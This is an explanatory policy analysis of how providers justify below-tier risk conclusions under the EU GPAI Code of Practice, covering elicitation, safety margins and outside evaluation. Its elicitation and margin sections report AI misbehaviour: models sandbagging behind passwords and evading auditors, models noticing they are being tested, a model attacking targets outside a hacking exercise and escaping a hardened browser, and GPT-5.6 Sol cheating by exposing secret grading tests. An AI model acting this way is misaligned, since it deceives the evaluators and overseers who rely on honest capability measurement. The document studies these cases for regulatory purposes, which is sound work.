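The executives who own the risk thus have a commercial interest in releasing the model. The practical advantage is that they also control the staff and budgets needed to reduce the risk. The independent executive is supposed to balance their influence, but the Code gives that person no veto, so a company could follow the suggested arrangement and still let its chief executive overrule the chief risk officer.

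The Framework has to describe how the company allocates responsibility in general, and the Model Report has to describe how the company actually reached its decision about the model. An official can compare the two. If the Framework gives a risk committee an important role and the Model Report doesn't mention the committee, the official can ask why.

Companies also have to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power under Measure 8.2, and promote a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3. The Code's examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk and not retaliating against those who report concerns to the authorities. These measures also affect the quality of the justification, because the people who ran the biological tests need to be able to object before the chief executive approves the release if they think the margin is too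 thin.

Measure 8.1 is hard to apply, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on it because it most needs clarification. The study interprets the measure by its ordinary wording, legal context and purpose, and compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It then offers priorities for implementing all three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Both are recommendations, and a company may still choose a structure that suits its size and organisation.

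### How much detail is enough?

The detail in a Model Report should be proportionate to the risk, according to the Code's recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation). A provider whose model scores no better than chance on every hacking test can reasonably write less about cyberattacks than one whose model is just below the risk tier for them.

Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger companies known as small mid-caps, may also reduce the report's level of detail "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". Samwald and colleagues apply this concession to the level of detail, so a small company must still justify why its model's risks are acceptable. In the biological example, a small company might describe its grading method in one page where a large one would write ten, but it couldn't leave out the safety margin.

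These two principles can conflict. A company with 100 employees could build a model as dangerous as a much larger competitor's. The company's size would be a reason for a shorter report, but the model's risk would be a reason for a longer one. The words "to the extent necessary" suggest that the company should leave out only what it lacks the capacity to provide.

Even if the Model Report gives only a high-level description, Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep fuller records of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release, and to give them to the AI Office on request. The provider must also keep track of its key decisions about risk.

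### What the public sees

Only national security law can justify redactions in the AI Office's copy, so a provider cannot cite trade secrets to withhold a test result from officials. For the public, Measure 10.2 requires only a summary, from which the provider may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

Providers must publish even this summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they and their critics could easily disagree about when it is. A provider could argue that publication adds nothing to the assessment because the AI Office already has the full report. A critic could reply that outside researchers often find flaws that companies and regulators miss, so publication helps assess almost any serious risk. The critic could also point out that the Code exempts models that are no riskier than a safe earlier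 model, and that this exemption would have little purpose if providers rarely had to publish anyway.

Providers have good reasons to keep some of the material private. A detailed account of which biological questions a model answered well could help someone misuse it, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would make those models' scores unreliable. These reasons don't apply equally to everything in the report. The company in the biological example could reveal its tier, its margin and the size of its study without helping anyone make a virus.

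When a provider publishes a summary of its model report, Measure 10.2 requires only high-level descriptions of the assessment results and of the provider's safety and security measures. The Code defines risk assessment to include determining whether the risks are acceptable, so readers should at least learn that the provider found them acceptable. The provider can leave out the size of the margin, the conditions under which its justification would fail, and any disagreement within the company about whether to release the model.

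## How hard must the provider try to bring out what the model can do?

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. A success is easier to interpret, because a model that breaks into a realistic test network has shown that it can do so. A below-tier conclusion is a claim about what a model cannot do, so it rests mostly on failures, which are more convincing the harder the testers tried to bring out the ability. Appendix 3 of the Code sets the standard for that effort.

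### The required level of effort

Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Samwald and colleagues define the target as the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", not only those the testers saw. The provider must use techniques that minimise the risk that weak testing misses an ability (under-elicitation) and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming on a test (sandbagging).

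The provider must at least match what the misusers in its own risk scenarios could do, whatever techniques it chooses. If a scenario involves a lone amateur, ordinary prompting may be enough. If it involves a criminal group with good programmers, the testers need to do what such a group could do with several weeks and a budget. The release method also matters, because anyone who can download a model can retrain it.

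A provider could try to lighten this duty by assuming that misusers are weak, but the state-of-the-art requirement would still apply. The Code's security rules give some idea of a strong opponent, describing attackers outside government as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That definition concerns model theft, but a similar group could also misuse the model.

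The testers must also match the expected context of use, for instance by giving the model the same tools that customers will have. The expected context includes products that the provider has planned or merely considered, and known uses of similar models if the provider cannot rule out that its own model will be used similarly. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add "dots", which are always-on agents that run on the model. A provider that is already considering such a product when it tests a model must test the model with equivalent software.

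As with its risk tiers, a provider can't defend weak elicitation by pointing to its competitors, because "state of the art" means more than best practice. Competitors would be a poor guide anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared reports from eight developers and found that five mentioned no elicitation techniques.

### How testers get more out of a model

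The simplest method is to give the model more **test-time compute**, the computation it uses while working on a task, by letting it reason for longer or try more often. If a model solves a hacking challenge in 5% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Which figure matters depends on the scenario. A hacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked and can keep trying until then, but a novice with 50 different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. Testers may also need higher **rate limits**, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time.

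**Scaffolding** is software around the model that stores its notes, splits long jobs into steps and carries out its commands. **Tools** are things the model can use, such as a search engine or a program for scanning networks. With both, a model that could otherwise only describe an attack may be able to attempt it.

**Prompt engineering** means improving the instructions given to the model, for example by adding worked examples or rewriting a request after studying why the model failed. **Fine-tuning** changes the model itself by training it on additional examples. Testers can use it to make a model better at biology or to stop it from refusing requests.

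Refusals can look like inability in the scores, so Appendix 3.4 gives testers access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that developers have not trained to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of Astra without its production safeguards on two benchmarks that involve turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The perfect score shows that Astra has the tested skill but can't show the limit of that skill, so a provider would need harder tests to place a model like this below a higher tier.

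### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day. Both were for ARC-AGI-3, its abstract reasoning benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in its memory. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

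| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none, so a tester who tried only one setting could have badly misjudged the others. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

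OpenAI had already seen this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

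ARC Prize had a good reason to use the Standard harness, since a fair comparison between models needs equal conditions, but a below-tier conclusion has a different purpose. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so a test without them would not match the expected context of use. If a risk tier began at 80% on a test like this one, Astra would fall below the tier with the Standard harness and far above it with the adapter. The puzzle games are harmless, and the gap between the two scores could be much smaller on a biology or hacking test.

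Providers also have less incentive to look for better settings after a low score on a dangerous-capability test. OpenAI looked for them because a low score on a well-known benchmark was embarrassing, but a higher score on a biological-weapons test might oblige a provider to add expensive safeguards or delay the launch.

### Models that recognise tests

Better software and more computing power are of limited use if the model is deliberately underperforming. A model that sandbags only during tests has to recognise them, and current models often can. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and tasks came from a test or from real use. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between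 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested may overstate how often it notices, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. But some models raise the subject without being asked. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for strategic deception and sabotage before its release. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at extra-high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, partly because Astra so often mentioned being tested and partly because Apollo had only three days.

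More realistic tests reduce the problem. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' real coding tasks with Astra, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. That was still more than the 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on their behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A capability score is still valid if the model recognised the test and did its best anyway. Test-awareness weakens evidence about a model's tendencies more, such as whether it resists shutdown. A provider may need that evidence to argue that the risk of losing control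 of the model is acceptable.

For a capability tier, then, the provider mainly needs to rule out deliberate underperformance. It can't rely on reading transcripts for this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to find the underperforming models. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three normal models. In the next round it could train the models, but it still classified only two correctly.

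Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. Both sandbagging models showed their full ability after the testers trained them on a single correct answer to a test question. Some honest models improved too, so the testers could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. A provider making a below-tier conclusion needs to know how well the model can perform, whether or not it was sandbagging. The score after training is better evidence of that ability than the earlier score.

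The method has limits. Taylor and colleagues deliberately trained their models to sandbag, built both from the same base model, and used questions with clear right answers. They warn that a model that underperforms for its own strategic reasons might be harder to correct. Examples from unrelated tests did not work, so a provider needs correct answers to the dangerous task itself. Those answers may be hazardous to write down in biology, and nobody can supply them for a task that no expert has completed.

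Even so, Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution. The Code lists fine-tuning only as an example of elicitation, but a provider that left it out would now have to explain how its other methods minimise the risk of sandbagging. Monitoring the model's written reasoning would be a weak answer, because OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on instruction in ways that monitors designed to catch sandbagging missed. That finding doesn't show whether Astra would underperform without being told to.

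### Sound tests and enough time

Elicitation cannot rescue a badly designed test. Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest ways to show this, including large samples, graders who do not know which answers came from which group, and repeated runs with different prompts. Prompts can change results a lot. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. After the testers rewrote the instructions to forbid internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

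Another suggestion is to keep test questions out of the training data. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen older software flaws during training, so it built a version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months. But leaked questions usually inflate a score, so they seldom make a below-tier conclusion look safer than it is. Software faults and refusals lower the score and do make the conclusion look safer, so Appendix 3.4 requires enough engineering support to find and fix them.

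A test result has external validity if it is informative about the world outside the test. A provider can support external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions, and sometimes by measuring the difference. In the replay of its employees' coding tasks, OpenAI gave another model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model wrongly picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% that would suggest it could not tell them apart.

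Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. It helps catch ordinary mistakes. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's published scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the original evaluation wrongly. A similar mistake in a weapons-related evaluation could place a model in the wrong risk tier.

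Appendix 3.4 also requires testers with suitable expertise, such as a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field, and gives them access to the model's internal activity where appropriate. With this access, testers can use methods that ordinary users cannot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

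Testers must also have enough time to design or adapt an evaluation, fix its faults, run it and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period appropriate for most risks and methods, not as a strict minimum. A team that reruns a familiar benchmark could probably justify less time, while a new laboratory study would need far more.

Twenty business days is about four weeks, which is long by the industry's current standards. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the same system card on 22 September, 13 business days later. Compliance is still possible at this pace, because a company can test several models at once, start before training ends, and reuse earlier work that still applies. But the earlier the testers start, the more the model may change before release, and a team that discovers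 a better harness in the final week may have no time to repeat its tests. The provider then has to choose between delaying the launch and relying on results it knows are too low.

These rules apply to the full risk assessment. The quick automated tests that providers run between full assessments do not have to follow Appendix 3, so a reassuring result from one of them cannot replace the evidence described here.

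### When a simpler test is enough

Under recital (a) of the Code, providers will often have to use the state of the art, unless a less advanced method allows them to "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. Appendix 3.2 does not repeat this exception, but the recitals guide its interpretation, so a provider could argue that the exception applies to elicitation too.

Few below-tier conclusions would qualify. The recital requires the provider to rule out the risk, and a model can be well below a tier and still pose some risk. A low score from a simple test also isn't conclusive, even if it is far below the tier. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%, and someone who saw only the lowest score would have had no reason to suspect the highest.

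A simple method can be conclusive if all its errors overestimate the danger. Testers might complete the hardest steps of a task for the model, supply every document it needs, and ask it to do only the easy steps that remain. If the model still fails after fine-tuning, more sophisticated scaffolding is unlikely to make it succeed at the whole task. A provider might also rely on a physical limit. For example, a model that produces only text cannot imitate a politician's voice by itself, so its provider may not need an elaborate voice-cloning test.

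That second argument rules out one route to harmful manipulation but doesn't cover written persuasion. In practice, the exception will often be used this way, because a model with systemic risk is by definition close to the most capable models. Such a model is unlikely to be so bad at programming or biology that a quick test could settle the whole question. A provider whose model is just below a tier has the weakest case for the exception, since a small improvement in elicitation could change the conclusion.

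### What a reader can check

A useful account of elicitation in the Model Report would let a reader compare the testers' methods and resources with those of the misusers in the risk scenarios. If a scenario involves a criminal group that spends three months building software around the model, but the testers spent two days adjusting prompts, the provider has not matched the misusers' effort. The reader can also compare the test harness with the product customers use.

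The most informative evidence would show how the score changed as the testers tried harder. Suppose a model's score on a hacking test rose from 30% to 38% and then to 40% as the testers improved their methods over three weeks. The shrinking gains would suggest that the testers were approaching the model's limit. If the score instead rose from 30% to 40% and then to 50%, another week of work might well have raised it further. The Code doesn't explicitly require such a record, so a provider could report only the first and final scores.

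The AI Office can ask for more detail. Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep track of why it chose a particular best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method if it relies on that method to comply with the Code. Officials could use this requirement to ask why the testers never tried fine-tuning, or why they stopped when they did.

They still couldn't learn from the report what an untried technique would have achieved, or reliably identify sandbagging from the random transcripts. The sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues found hardest to detect had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like ordinary incompetence. The provider can't fully resolve these doubts either, so it has to allow for them in its safety margin.

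## How large must the safety margin be?

The safety margin is the gap between a provider's estimate of a model's risk and the level it would no longer accept. If a risk tier for hacking starts at a score of 60% and the model scores 59%, the model is below the tier, but a better test or another month of training could put it in the tier. The Code requires a margin that allows for such possibilities but doesn't specify its size or how to calculate it.

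### What the margin has to cover

Under Measure 4.1, the margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". It must also take into account possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in three things:

- **The sources of the risk.** For example, the model may become more capable after the provider has assessed it.
- **The assessment.** The testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past.
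- **The safeguards.** People may get around them or switch them off, or the model itself may subvert them.

The measure comes closest to offering a method when it refers to past accuracy. A provider can compare its estimates for earlier models with what those models were later found to be capable of. Suppose its last four models eventually scored 3, 5, 8 and 12 points more than they did at release. The average gain is 7 points, but an allowance of 7 would have been too small for two of the four models. An allowance of 12 would have covered them all, though four models is a small sample. Gains can also be much larger. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points on ARC Prize's public puzzle games when OpenAI changed two settings.

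Doubts about safeguards affect the acceptance determination more than the below-tier conclusion, provided that the testers used a version of the model without safeguards. Small drops in the refusal rate can matter a lot. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, so 8.5% got through. If a new technique lowered refusals to 83%, twice as many would get through. OpenAI has further filters behind the model's refusals, but any provider that relies on safeguards should base its margin on how often they fail.

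The word "appropriate" suggests a wider margin where a mistake would do more harm. Samwald and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. However, they spell out only one consequence, that providers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. A provider must also allow for extra uncertainty if it could not find a qualified outside evaluator, and a separate margin applies when it compares its model with an earlier one.

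The margin can be qualitative, because the Code lets providers estimate risk in words. A provider that rates a risk as "moderate" could leave a margin by applying the safeguards it has planned for a "high" risk. This is better than no margin, but an official would find it hard to tell whether one step up the scale is enough.

METR's sample Framework shows how little a provider might write about the safety margin. It repeats the Code's three kinds of uncertainty and contains a commitment to a margin appropriate to each risk, but it gives no figure. A reader therefore couldn't tell whether a model that scored 59% against a tier of 60% would pass.

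### A worked example

Suppose a provider's cyber tier begins at 60% on a battery of hacking tasks, and its model scores 41%. The provider makes three allowances:

- 7 points for sampling error, because the model may have been unlucky with these particular tasks. A battery of about 190 independent tasks would give an error of this size.
- 9 points for stronger elicitation than its testers managed.
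- 6 points for gains in capability over the next six months.

Adding these to the score gives 41 + 7 + 9 + 6 = 63%. The model might be above the tier, so the below-tier conclusion fails.

The provider could instead use the standard formula for combining independent random errors, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives √(7² + 9² + 6²), or about 13 points. The total falls to 54%, so the conclusion now holds, even though the provider has run no new tests.

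The formula gives a smaller total because independent random errors partly cancel out. One may make a score too low while another makes it too high. Sampling error can go in either direction, but the other two allowances are for upward shifts. Testers who try harder keep the best result they find, so stronger elicitation can raise the estimate of the model's ability but not lower it. Further training is also meant to improve the model. Upward shifts can't cancel out, even if they are independent, so the provider has to add them.

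A provider could still object that simple addition assumes the worst about everything at once. That objection is reasonable if it has good evidence about the likely size of each shift. Suppose it expects stronger elicitation to add 5 points, give or take 4, and further training to add 4 points, give or take 2. The worst cases are still 9 and 6. It can add the expected shifts to the score, which gives 50%, and then use the formula only for the remaining uncertainty:

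| Method | Calculation | Result | Below 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add every allowance | 41 + 7 + 9 + 6 | 63% | No |
| Treat every allowance as random error | 41 + √(7² + 9² + 6²) | 54% | Yes |
| Add expected shifts, then combine the uncertainties | 41 + 5 + 4 + √(7² + 4² + 2²) | 58% | Yes |

The last method is the most defensible of the three, but it needs the most evidence. The provider must justify its expected shifts, perhaps from its record with earlier models, and show that the uncertainties are independent. If the three uncertainties tended to be large together, they would add up to 13 points and the total would be 63% again.

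The Code does not specify which method is right. A provider using any of them could say that it had accounted for all the uncertainties. An official who objected to the 54% could point out that Measure 3.4 requires state-of-the-art methods for estimating risk, and that a formula for random error is a poor way to estimate shifts that are all upward. But the official would have to make that argument, because the Code does not explicitly forbid the calculation.

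The provider can also justify a smaller margin with better testing. If it used four times as many tasks, the sampling error would halve to 3.5 points, and even simple addition would give 59.5%. Testing more often would also reduce the margin, because the allowance for later gains only has to last until the next assessment. METR's sample commits the developer to a full reassessment of its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions. It also requires quick checks whenever effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) doubles. A company that improves its models rapidly would need either a wide margin or frequent tests.

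### When nobody agrees on the score

The example uses a fixed score of 41%, but sometimes a score depends on the testers' judgement. METR (2026) had this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

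| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

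When a model cheats by taking an answer instead of working it out, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the work, because cheating may have been easier. Counting such attempts as failures therefore risks making the model look weaker than it is. This is a problem for a below-tier conclusion, which needs a capability estimate that is unlikely to be too low.

The November 2025 version of METR's own sample Framework sets the tier for AI research at machine-learning projects that take experts 40 hours, rather than eight. METR's software tasks differ from those projects, so comparing their results with this tier is only a rough guide. Only one of the three results, 11.3 hours, is below 40, and its confidence interval reaches the tier. If the provider expected the time horizon to triple over six months, the 11.3 hours would become 34 and the top of the interval would become 120.

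In a Model Report, this result would support the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol can do software tasks that take people several hours, but not, by itself, the claim that the model is below a 40-hour tier.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. A provider could argue the same way, since the Code requires it to consider all its evidence. But it would need a margin for that evidence too, because a trend shows only roughly what to expect from the next model, and the model being assessed may be an exception.

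An earlier METR estimate would leave a comfortable margin below a 40-hour tier. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Even if the top of that range tripled, it would be 17.5 hours, less than half of the 40-hour threshold. The same evidence would not be enough for an eight-hour tier, because the tripled figure would exceed it.

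### When a careful trial is too small

Human trials avoid some of these problems because they measure what people achieve with a model, but they can leave just as much doubt. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.

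The main result was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) did, compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered novices' success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

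As with the small study in the biological-weapons example, the lack of a significant difference would not put a model below a tier that starts at a doubling of the success rate, because both ranges extend well past 2. The trial was also unlikely to detect such an effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but at the rates they actually saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

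The trial could support a below-tier conclusion if the tier started at a tripling. The top of the range would be 0.38 below the tier, and that gap would have to allow for everything the trial missed. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Determined misusers might get more help from the same models, and newer models may also help more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The developer of a 2026 model could cite the trial as evidence that laboratory work was a real obstacle for novices in 2025, but it would need new evidence about its own model.

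The trial also supports one argument for a smaller margin. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and both predictions were much too high. The models did very well on written biology tests, yet they often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If a tier concerns success in a laboratory, a provider that has used only written tests could argue that the scores overstate the danger.

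This is a fair point about the models of mid-2025, but one trial is limited evidence, and its results also hint that the gap might close. People with AI got further than the others at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, even though they did not finish more often. With more time or a better model, some of that progress might have led to completed work.

### Building the margin in

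A provider can calculate the margin separately for each model, as in the worked example, or build it into its rules, for instance by setting an **alert threshold**. This is a score, set below the tier, that triggers closer assessment or stronger safeguards. The allowances in the worked example add up to 22 points, so the alert threshold would be 38%. The model's score of 41% would trigger the alert, although it is well below the tier's 60%.

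Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, reports in its analysis *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in which a model stayed below even the alert threshold.

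A result below the alert threshold is much stronger evidence than one between the threshold and the risk tier. A model that has passed the threshold has used up part of its margin, so the provider needs new evidence that reduces the uncertainty, such as a larger test or more thorough elicitation. The alert serves no purpose if the provider merely observes that the model is still some way below the tier.

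The main advantage of an alert threshold is that the provider sets it before seeing the score, so the provider can't shrink the margin to fit the result. But the provider still chooses the threshold. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

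Another way to build in a margin is **precautionary classification**, which means treating a model as above the tier unless the provider can rule that out. OpenAI did this with Astra. Its Critical tier for cyberattacks covers models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra's early results were too strong to rule out this tier. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, expanded monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

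OpenAI reached a firm conclusion 25 days later, on 1 September, when it announced that it now believed Astra had reached the Critical tier. In tests led by experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have spent more than three weeks developing the model under weaker controls.

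Precautionary classification is useful when the evidence is not a single score, as when OpenAI relied partly on expert judgement. But "cannot rule out" is an imprecise standard. Nobody can be completely certain that an advanced model lacks an ability, so the provider has to decide how much doubt to accept. OpenAI acted after unusually strong results, so we can't infer much about how it would respond to weaker ones.

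Caution can also hinder legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some of it, including work by people defending computer systems. If a provider applied the same safeguards to a model that was really below the tier, users would face the same disruption for little benefit. The approach also does not remove the need for a margin elsewhere, since a provider that places its model in one tier must still show that the model is safely below another.

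### Should there be a fixed number?

The strongest reason for a fixed margin is that it would be hard to manipulate after the tests. If the Code required a gap of 20 points below every tier, the model in the worked example would fail because 41% is only 19 points below 60%, and no choice of formula could change that. Officials could check the rule in minutes, and companies would know that no competitor could gain an advantage by choosing more optimistic allowances.

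Tiers use different units, so one fixed margin would not suit them all. A gap of 20 points makes sense for a test scored in percentages but not for a time horizon in hours or a ratio of success rates. The Code could instead set the margin as a fraction of the tier's value, such as one third, but the same fraction could be too narrow for one test and too wide for another. For a 40-hour tier, a model would have to score below about 27 hours, and a model whose time horizon was doubling every few months could go from there to the tier before the next assessment. On a test where scores barely changed from one model to the next, the same margin might be wider than necessary.

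A fixed margin would also be the same for good and bad tests. A provider that had tested 1,000 tasks and spent months on elicitation would need the same margin as one that had tested 50 tasks in a week. More careful testing would not reduce the margin a provider needs, and the margin might be too small for careless testing.

Most importantly, providers choose their own tiers. If the Code required a 20-point margin, a provider that wanted to release models scoring up to 60% could set its tier at 80%. It would then have to justify the position of the tier instead of the size of the margin. A fixed margin would constrain providers much more if the Code also fixed the tiers.

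A fixed procedure would avoid most of these problems. The provider could commit in its Framework, before testing a model, to a method for calculating the margin, list each allowance with the evidence for it, and add together any shifts in the same direction. It could then use different figures for biology and hacking, and better testing would still reduce the margin.

The Code comes close to requiring this, because the margin is part of the decision-making method that the Framework must already describe. A provider that chose its method after seeing the score would find it hard to claim that it had described the method beforehand. The AI Office can also ask for the calculation behind the margin in the Model Report. In the worked example, it could see whether the provider had reached 63%, 58% or 54%, and ask why.

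## When must independent outside evaluators test the model?

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent outside evaluators, as well as the provider's own staff, to test a model before it goes on the market, unless one of two exceptions applies. Neither exception depends on risk tiers, so a provider can't skip outside testing on the grounds that its model is below a tier, however far below it seems to be. The provider bases that conclusion largely on its own tests, which the outside evaluators are there to check.

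### The rule and its exceptions

Samwald and colleagues hold outside evaluations to the same standards as internal ones, including state-of-the-art elicitation, so having an expert chat with the model for an afternoon would not be enough. But they set no minimum number of evaluators or tests, and the Code's principle of proportionality probably allows a lighter outside evaluation where the risk is clearly remote.

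A provider may do without outside evaluators in two situations:

- **The model is a similarly safe or safer model.** This means that it is no riskier than an earlier model whose risks count as acceptable.
- **The provider could not appoint anyone qualified.** It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

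The Code does not define "early", but its other time periods give some idea of what it means. A public call of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of 20 business days takes eight weeks, and the provider also needs time to choose an evaluator, sign a contract and set up access. A provider that began looking three weeks before launch could hardly claim to have searched early. One that already works with suitable evaluators can start later, because the public call is only an example of how to search.

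The exception covers a failure to appoint evaluators, not just a failure to find them. If three qualified organisations answer a provider's call but all decline because it offers only three days with the model, the provider has failed to appoint anyone. However, Appendix 3.5 also requires the provider to give evaluators adequate time, so an official could argue that it never made a proper offer. A disagreement over fees would be harder to judge because the Code doesn't specify how much a provider should be willing to pay.

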